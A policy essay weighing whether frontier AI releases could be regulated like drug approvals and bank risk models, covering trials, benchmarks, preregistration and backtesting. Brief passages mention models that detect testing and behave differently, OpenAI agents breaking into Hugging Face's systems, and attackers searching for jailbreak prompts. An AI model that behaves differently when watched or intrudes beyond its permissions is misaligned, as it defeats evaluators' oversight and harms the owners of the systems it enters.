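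OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration gave the company the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI had objected to this kind of government access process becoming the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

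### Whether this amounts to licensing

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers" before a company could release a model, according to PYMNTS's summary of the interview, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

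Critics on the left and right think the government is licensing models anyway. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls threaten every developer that might decline a "voluntary" request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calls it the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and suspects that the ban had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with the model's dangers.

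The critics are right that developers now have reason to treat the government's requests as orders. But this is still very different from what the FDA does. The American government has stopped releases without requiring any particular test or publishing a standard that a model must meet. When the FDA turned Merck down, it listed what was wrong and what would fix it, whereas Anthropic at first had to work out for itself what the government was worried about.

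The difference affects the evidence that developers produce. After the ban, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its research. Some of this extended nearly two years of cooperation, but it fits the theory that firms offer more when a regulator can refuse them permission. Still, a developer that does not know the standard cannot plan tests to meet it.

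The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies have read it, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose access to the models.

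A compulsory system would need a firmer legal basis. According to a Just Security analysis, courts would quickly block a permit system unless the president could point to an existing law or Congress passed a new one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

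### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

European officials have clearer powers, but most apply after a model's release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

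But the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's answer. Approval regulation would need both compulsory tests and a requirement to get permission before release. Europe has only the tests, while in June the United States had something like the permission requirement but no compulsory tests.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs.

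| Condition | How drug regulation meets it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, and the FDA registers each one under study |
| Identifiable firms | A named company, the sponsor, files the application and answers for it |
| Measurable risks | Scientists know most of the likely harms, and trials are large enough to estimate how often they occur |
| Observable testing | Trials involve outside hospitals, doctors and statisticians |
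| Observable development | Insurers, pharmacies and police make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale |
| A suitable industry structure | Few enough firms compete for regulators to watch them, and doctors control the use of many drugs |

*Certified Safe* (2024), which is more favourable to approval regulation for frontier models than they are, also lists steps governments should take first. Each condition can be checked against real cases from 2026.

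An approval would have to cover a particular model with particular safeguards and a particular group of users, because one model can be released as more than one product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to vetted partners. When Anthropic added the new filter to Fable, it changed the product without changing the model.

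Once a drug is approved, its maker needs the FDA's permission for a major change to how the drug is made, but only has to notify the agency of a moderate change and can list minor ones in an annual report. An AI regulator could similarly require a new approval for further training that might add dangerous abilities, but only a notice for a stricter filter. Sorting the changes would be the hard part, because new software around a model can make it more dangerous without any further training.

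A few well-known companies train frontier models, but many others adapt and sell them. Carpenter and Ezell worry that these other companies would lack the expertise, money and inside information to test a model properly. But the FDA deals with a drug's sponsor, not with everyone who helped to discover it. An AI law could likewise make one company responsible for each model, and for any business customers it allows to weaken the safeguards. This would work as long as the company controlled access to the model, but would fail once it published the weights.

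The weakest point in the case for requiring permission before an AI model is released is that its risks are hard to measure. Experts may know of a danger but have no basis for estimating its probability, and there may be dangers no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial firms ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

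The Fable dispute was partly about measurement. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

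A regulator could avoid estimating probabilities by comparing each new model with what people can already use. Anthropic defended Fable this way. But if every model only has to be about as safe as the last one, a regulator could approve a long series of small increases in danger. It would need a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without AI.

**Testing.** A developer can test its model in private as often as it likes and report only the best results. This would be much harder for a drug company, because a trial needs hundreds of patients and the cooperation of outside doctors. But the FDA cannot repeat a phase III trial to check it, while an AI regulator with access to a model can run its own tests within days. Before launching Fable, Anthropic had American and British government testers, private organisations and its own teams attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in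 total. AI could therefore meet this condition better than drugs do, if the law guaranteed access.

**Development and internal use.** Requiring approval before release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether companies should also need regulators' approval for large training runs, some later modifications or the operation of large data centres.

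Drug regulation also requires permission before human trials. Merck needed the FDA's clearance before the first volunteer took suvorexant. The closest equivalent for AI would be to require permission before a developer lets a new model act on its own with access to the internet or to the company's research computers. Officials would have to know that the model existed, so developers would probably have to report large training runs and undergo inspections to check that they had done so.

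The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further by requiring developers to get permission to work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). A new department would define "advanced" and have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. This would make development much easier to observe, but it would give one official control over a whole field of research. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

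An American approval requirement would still not cover foreign developers. Carpenter and Ezell find some encouragement in drug regulation, where Europe moved towards the stricter American standard and the United States did not loosen its own. But drug companies accepted American rules because they wanted to sell to Americans, and a foreign developer that gives its model weights away may not need American customers.

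**The industry's structure.** AI is easier to regulate because it has few developers, and high training costs may keep that number small. But it has no equivalent of the doctors and pharmacists who stand between a drug company and its patients. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can do some of their work by checking who its customers are and watching for misuse. It can also withdraw the model much faster than a drug company can withdraw a drug. Anthropic switched off a model used by hundreds of millions of people the day the order arrived.

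None of this works for open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls help only at certain chokepoints. Anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards, so a regulator would have to test the model with the changes its most skilled attacker might make.

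Frontier AI in 2026 thus nearly meets the conditions on firms and testing, at least for models that stay on a developer's servers. It could meet the conditions on products and development if Congress wrote suitable rules. No law could supply the missing knowledge of the risks, which is a reason to limit the first approvals to dangers that testers can already measure reasonably well, such as the ability to attack computer systems.

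### Delay, and the advantage to large companies

Requiring permission before release can also do harm by keeping good products off the market. Krishnan said that an agency like the FDA would put "sand in the gears" of AI progress. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing can come to protect established companies from competition, and that it would be better for standards to emerge from industry practice. RANE warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals.

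Economists have studied this problem in medicine for half a century. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. But the number had begun to fall before the law passed. Many older drugs also failed the FDA's later review, so some of the missing drugs would probably have done patients little good.

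In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Safer drugs of the same type did save lives after heart attacks, so the American delay harmed some patients as well as protecting others.

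The best evidence that delay does harm comes from the faster drug reviews that followed the introduction of company fees in 1992. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 could have been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. This supports deciding quickly, but gives little support for removing the approval requirement, because companies still had to run the same trials. Reviewers can also make mistakes when rushed, as the research on FDA deadlines suggests.

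The voluntary American framework allows 30 days, which is short compared with a drug review. But a new drug can have more than a decade of protected sales, while a rival may overtake an AI model within months. If a model leads the market for six months, a 30-day wait uses a sixth of that time. The wait also delays people who would use the model to repair software. Giving trusted partners early access, as the government did with Mythos, reduces this problem but gives large companies another advantage.

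The worry about incumbents is also reasonable, since a large company can more easily afford lawyers and a testing department. An approval regulator can favour early entrants without meaning to. Carpenter and colleagues argued in 2010 that the FDA has less reason to hurry a drug when patients already have several others for the same disease, so later entrants wait longer. In AI the effect might be the opposite. The first model to reach a new level of ability would get the hardest examination, and developers of later models could argue that the danger already existed. Congress could exempt companies that spend little on AI research, unless they published a model with dangerous abilities.

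Requiring permission before release is most valuable when a mistake cannot be undone. If a model runs on a company's own servers, a regulator could accept a short review and rely partly on its power to order a withdrawal. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the case for a longer review is strongest for open-weight models. American law may also be least helpful for these models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

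## Controlled trials and tests fixed in advance

The FDA's power to refuse a drug would produce little reliable evidence if companies could test the drug however they liked. A company could choose patients who were already recovering, measure twenty aspects of their health and report the one that improved most. US law therefore requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA's regulations define that phrase. No comparable rules bind AI developers when they test their models, though some researchers have begun to run proper trials.

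### How a trial isolates the effect of a drug

People with insomnia sleep better in some weeks than in others, and some improve because they expect a pill to work. A trial has to separate the drug's effect from everything else that could change the result. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, treats the choice of control and the way patients are assigned to treatment as the two critical parts of the design.

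The control group takes a dummy pill or an existing treatment, which shows what would have happened without the new drug. Patients are assigned to the groups at random. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their sickest patients, or to those most likely to do well. Random assignment spreads age, severity and other influences about evenly between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure.

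Where possible, trials use blinding, which means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. This can be difficult when the drug has a noticeable effect. When a company tested a skin patch containing capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, patients could have recognised the real patch by its sting. So the company gave the control group a patch with a little capsaicin, enough to irritate the skin but supposedly too weak to relieve pain.

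Before seeing any results, the company also names the trial's main endpoint (the outcome the trial is designed to measure) and writes down how it will analyse the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to improve any one measure of health. A company that looks at 20 unrelated measures then has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent improvement.

The trial must also be large enough. If a drug cuts deaths from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller trial would probably miss it, and a careless reader might conclude that the drug did not work.

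### When a surrogate endpoint misleads

Waiting for patients to have heart attacks or die takes years, so drug companies often use a surrogate endpoint instead. This is a measurement, such as a blood test, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Some surrogates are reliable, such as blood pressure, because doctors know from long experience that lowering it prevents strokes.

Other surrogate measures have failed badly. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as the company had hoped. Pfizer then tested it in a trial of more than 15,000 patients, with heart attacks, strokes and similar events as the main endpoint. According to the FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017), patients on the drug were 25 per cent more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58 per cent more likely to die than those on the placebo, although the drug had improved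 their cholesterol. It also raised blood pressure, and a cholesterol test cannot detect harm to the heart from other causes.

A surrogate can also mislead because it accompanies a disease without causing it, or because the improvement is too small to help. Eli Lilly's semagacestat lowered blood levels of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, but patients taking it declined faster than those who were not. Brivanib acted against liver tumours, but patients taking it lived a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months for those on the existing drug.

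All three are among 22 products that had promising results in phase II and disappointing ones in phase III. The larger trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. FDA staff picked these examples from a larger pool, so they can't be used to estimate how often phase II results mislead. Still, a product with a plausible mechanism and an encouraging early trial can fail in a larger one, even if it already works against a related disease.

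### What companies publish when they can choose

Companies had to give the FDA the results of all their antidepressant trials but could choose which to publish. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and colleagues measured selective reporting by comparing the results submitted to the FDA with those published in journals. The comparison covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

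| The FDA's judgement | Trials | What appeared in journals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 published as positive, 1 unpublished |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 published as such, 11 published as if positive, 22 unpublished |

A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's count 51 per cent had. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Most of them probably did work, but less well than doctors believed.

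Registration seems to have helped. The US government opened a public register of trials in 2000, and leading journals began to require registration in 2005. When Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants in 2022, companies had reported 7 of 15 unfavourable trials accurately. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that, among large heart-disease trials funded by the US government, 17 of 30 published before 2000 had found a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. They suspected the share fell because researchers could no longer choose their endpoint after seeing the data. Better ordinary care may also explain some of the fall, since it leaves a new treatment less room to show a benefit.

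### The FDA's move towards one trial

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the norm. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

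They acknowledge that a second trial makes an inert drug much less likely to pass by luck. The chance is 2.5 per cent, or 250 in 10,000, for one trial and 2.5 per cent of that, or about 6 in 10,000, for two. But they argue that companies no longer test inert substances at random, because biology now gives good reasons to expect a drug to work. They also point out that two badly designed trials can both be wrong.

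An invented example shows how much those prior reasons matter. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials and 100 of them work. Each trial passes a working drug 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 2.5 per cent of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If each drug must pass two trials, 81 working drugs pass and probably no useless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, one trial each would pass 450 working drugs and only about 12 useless ones, so the second trial would matter much less.

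The capsaicin patch shows the risk of relying on one trial. Regulators had already approved it for nerve pain after shingles, and its first large trial in patients with HIV-related nerve pain succeeded, but the second, which had a similar design, failed. Under the new default, the first trial and the earlier approval might have been enough for regulators to approve the patch for HIV-related nerve pain too.

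The change is not final. Under the FDA's June draft, companies would plan mainly around one trial with supporting evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the agency could then have to justify any demand for a second trial. The draft also warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too weak for a drug that seemed unlikely to work. The draft is not binding, and Makary and Prasad have since left their posts. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports a retreat from some of the policies Makary announced in journals, so the draft is a better guide to the agency's position than the February article.

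Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies behind an approval was already one. He worries about the strength of the evidence. An AI regulator relying on a single study would have more reason to worry, because nobody understands a model's workings well enough to use them as supporting evidence.

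### How much a clean record proves

Even a well-run trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of patients. The chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. It could still be 1 in 2,000, which would mean 500 cases among a million patients.

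AI models have far more users than most drugs. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of a model and sees no dangerous failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If people use the model 100 million times a day, up to 30,000 failures a day remain possible. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from real use. A developer that runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 results, but if failure depends mainly on the prompt, those results give little more information than 100 tests would. The limit is then nearer 3 per cent than 0.03 per cent.

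Tests also leave out whole kinds of use. Suppose one use in a hundred is a long task in which the model controls someone's computer, and the model does serious damage in 1 per cent of those tasks. If the tests contain only short questions, the developer could run a billion of them without a failure, while users would suffer 10,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that tests before release give a narrow view because people find new uses and change their behaviour in response to the model. A developer can draw test prompts from records of how people used its last model, but those records will not include what people try only because the new model can do it.

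The rule of three does not help against an attacker. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely find it. Someone who uses a computer to try a million different prompts has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it and share it. Red teamers can prove that such a prompt exists by finding one, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from finding none.

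### Randomised studies of help from AI

Testers can measure one kind of danger from AI almost exactly as drug companies measure a drug's benefit, by giving some people an AI model and comparing them with people who don't have one. In the most ambitious such trial so far, Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

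Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

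Another team found a very different result with written work. In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues reported on novices who worked on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of four sets of problems. Knowing what to do in a laboratory evidently differs from being able to do it. A written test is a surrogate endpoint for the real danger, and these two studies suggest that it can exaggerate how much a model helps.

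In a preregistered trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever method they would normally use. Users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's answers. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, but it tested models from 2024.

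People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, which is another reason to have a control group. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. By February 2026, programmers from the first study seemed to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough that AI may not have helped at all. METR did not trust the new figure because many programmers refused to join or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

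Drug researchers have the same difficulty when patients will not risk getting a placebo. With AI it may become permanent, since it is hard to find people who will work without a tool they use every day. Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Active Site published its results about six months after its laboratory work ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. A regulator could not wait for a new trial of every model, but it could use occasional large trials to learn which quick tests predict real danger, much as long trials established that blood pressure predicts strokes.

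### What benchmark scores measure

Most AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score automatically. A benchmark score is a surrogate for something people care about, such as whether a model can do a programmer's job, and few developers have shown how closely the two are related.

If a test's questions are on the internet, a model may have memorised the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real faults in public software, which a model must repair. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original human repairs from memory. OpenAI also checked 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests or instructions, so some correct repairs had counted as failures.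 Memorisation had therefore raised scores while the faulty tasks had lowered them, and nobody could say by how much.

A repair can also pass the automatic tests without being good work. METR asked people who maintain some of these software projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements.

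Developers can also choose which results to publish, as the antidepressant makers did. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A fluke with a 1 in 40 chance in one attempt has about an even chance of happening at least once in 27 attempts.

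Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, but it may not make a benchmark measure the right thing. Dave and colleagues built a simulation in which AI companies, customers and regulators respond to published scores. In the simulation, switching to secret test sets narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation cannot show what real companies would do, but it gives a reason to check even secret benchmarks against outcomes.

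A single score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in reading pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

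These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. The gap still matters for safety testing, where an average score is not enough. A test for dangerous abilities should check whether the model ever succeeds, because an attacker can try many times. Safeguards have to hold every time, so a test of them should count even one failure.

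### Registering AI evaluations in advance

Some researchers want AI testers to adopt preregistration, which means publishing a plan before collecting results. Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed it for research on language software in 2021, and Jake Hofman and colleagues for predictive models in 2023. For a frontier model, a useful plan would name the exact version, the software around it and the computing power allowed for each question. It would also say how many attempts count, which results the testers may exclude, and what score would stop the release. If the plan doesn't set that score, a developer can dismiss a bad result by deciding afterwards that the test was unimportant.

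The plan would have to state what the test is evidence for. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For instance, a developer that registered a written biology test could not later present the score as proof of what a novice can do in a laboratory.

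If an AI test is fixed in advance, a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Drug regulators don't face this problem, because a molecule cannot be trained to pass a trial. The evaluator could keep the questions secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would reveal any later change. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a related approach that Google DeepMind is trying, which uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. Such a system could let an outsider test a model without either side revealing its secrets. It would not stop developers from training on similar questions, or models from behaving differently when they recognise a test.

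Preregistration also works only for questions that testers already know how to ask. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on existing benchmarks. Testers need freedom to investigate strange behaviour they did not foresee. Drug researchers explore their data too, but the FDA gives more weight to results from analyses the company specified in advance. AI testers could make the same distinction by preregistering the tests that will determine whether a model is released and reporting everything else as exploratory.

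Someone would also have to enforce the register. Otherwise a developer could run an evaluation, see the score and then register the plan. To prevent this, an outside evaluator would need to hold the questions or see the logs of earlier runs. Registration has not secured full compliance even in medicine, where Kaplan found that the results of studies behind new drugs took longer on average to become public than the one year the law allows.

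## Checking a firm's own risk models

A large bank forecasts its possible losses every day, and its supervisor can compare each forecast with what happened. Unlike a drug trial, this testing is ongoing. It lets a regulator use a firm's own risk estimates without having to trust them. However, it depends on outcomes that are frequent and well recorded, and even then some banks have evaded it.

### Why supervisors accept banks' own models

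The Basel Committee's 1988 accord sorted assets into a few crude categories. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a weak company as for a loan to a strong one, so it could take more risk without holding more capital. Large banks had built detailed models of their trading risks, using data that no outsider had. In 1996 the committee let a bank use its own model to set the capital for its trading business if its supervisor approved the model and could keep checking it. The committee extended this option to loans in 2004.

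The danger is that capital is expensive for a bank's shareholders, so the bank gains from a model that gives low estimates.

Most trading models estimated value at risk, the loss a bank should rarely exceed over a given period. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $100 million at 99 per cent confidence, it should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. One simple way for a bank to estimate this is to work out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, and pick the loss that only five of those days would have exceeded. If markets were calm over those 500 days, the estimate will be low. Value at risk also doesn't measure how large the losses could be on the worst days.

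The 1996 rules required a bank to hold roughly three times its ten-day value at risk as capital for trading risk. The multiplier allowed for errors in the model, and supervisors could raise it if the model performed badly.

### How a bank validates a model

Model validation is an independent check that a quantitative model is sound and fit for its use. For 15 years the main American standard was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly. It covered models that banks use for many purposes, including trading, deciding who gets a mortgage, pricing bonds and planning for a recession.

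The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. These critics need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough standing to make managers act. The guidance warns that a model's users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

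Validation had three parts. For a model that predicted how many mortgage borrowers would default, validators would first examine its design, for instance whether its data included a period of falling house prices. They would then monitor it in use, checking that the data still arrived correctly and that nobody had changed the code without permission. Finally, they would compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. The agencies expected a bank to review each model at least once a year, and to stop using or tightly restrict any model with serious faults.

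Each bank was also supposed to keep an inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. An inventory helps a bank notice when several of its models rely on the same doubtful assumption. It also gives examiners a list to choose from, so the bank does not decide which models they see.

Because the validators work for the bank, only the examiners' work counts as verification in the sense used here. The examiners read the validators' reports, ask what the bank changed as a result, and test some of the models themselves. A small team of examiners can cover a bank with hundreds of models this way, provided the bank's validators are good. AI developers have internal safety teams that could do the validators' job, but no examiners have a legal right to check those teams' work.

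### What the 2026 guidance kept and dropped

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas but contains far fewer detailed expectations.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent challenge | Validators need incentives, competence and influence | Kept, but the quality of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |
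| Parts of validation | Design, monitoring, and comparison with outcomes | All three kept, in far less detail |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | Described as common industry practice |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using theory and assumptions | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules are excluded |
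| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank does not comply | Examiners could criticise it | Examiners will not criticise it for that alone |

The agencies also left generative AI out of the new guidance.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, reports that banks had complained of examiners applying the old guidance too rigidly, especially at small banks. The complaint is fair if a bank with a few simple models had to produce the same paperwork as a large trading bank. But the agencies could have exempted small banks and kept firmer expectations for large ones.

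The last row of the table probably matters most. The agencies can still act against a bank whose poor handling of models is unsafe or breaks the law. But an examiner who finds that a large bank has not validated an important model now has to argue that the omission is dangerous, which is harder to do before the model has lost any money.

### The Basel backtest

Backtesting compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions every quarter. These are the days, out of about the last 250 trading days, when it lost more than its value at risk. An accurate 99 per cent model should produce two or three.

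Luck makes the count hard to interpret. If each day is independent, an accurate model gives exactly *k* exceptions with a probability of

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero, one, two, three and four exceptions, the formula gives 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. These add up to 89.2 per cent, so an accurate model has a 10.8 per cent chance of producing five or more.

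If the model really covers only 98 per cent of days, exceptions are twice as common as the bank has told its supervisor. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 gives chances of 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 per cent for zero, one, two, three and four exceptions. The faulty model therefore has a 43.9 per cent chance of producing four exceptions or fewer.

No single cut-off would catch most bad models without also condemning many good ones. So the committee divided the results into three zones.

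| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor will normally raise the multiplier unless the bank shows that its model is sound. The bank looks for the cause of each exception. It may have recorded an overseas office's positions wrongly, which would be serious, or markets may have moved in an unusual way. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic, and the bank must start improving the model immediately.

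More data would help. With 1,000 days of data, a supervisor could set a cutoff that would fail an accurate model about 5 per cent of the time and pass a model with 98 per cent coverage only about 15 per cent of the time. But collecting that data would take four years, and by then the bank might have changed what it trades.

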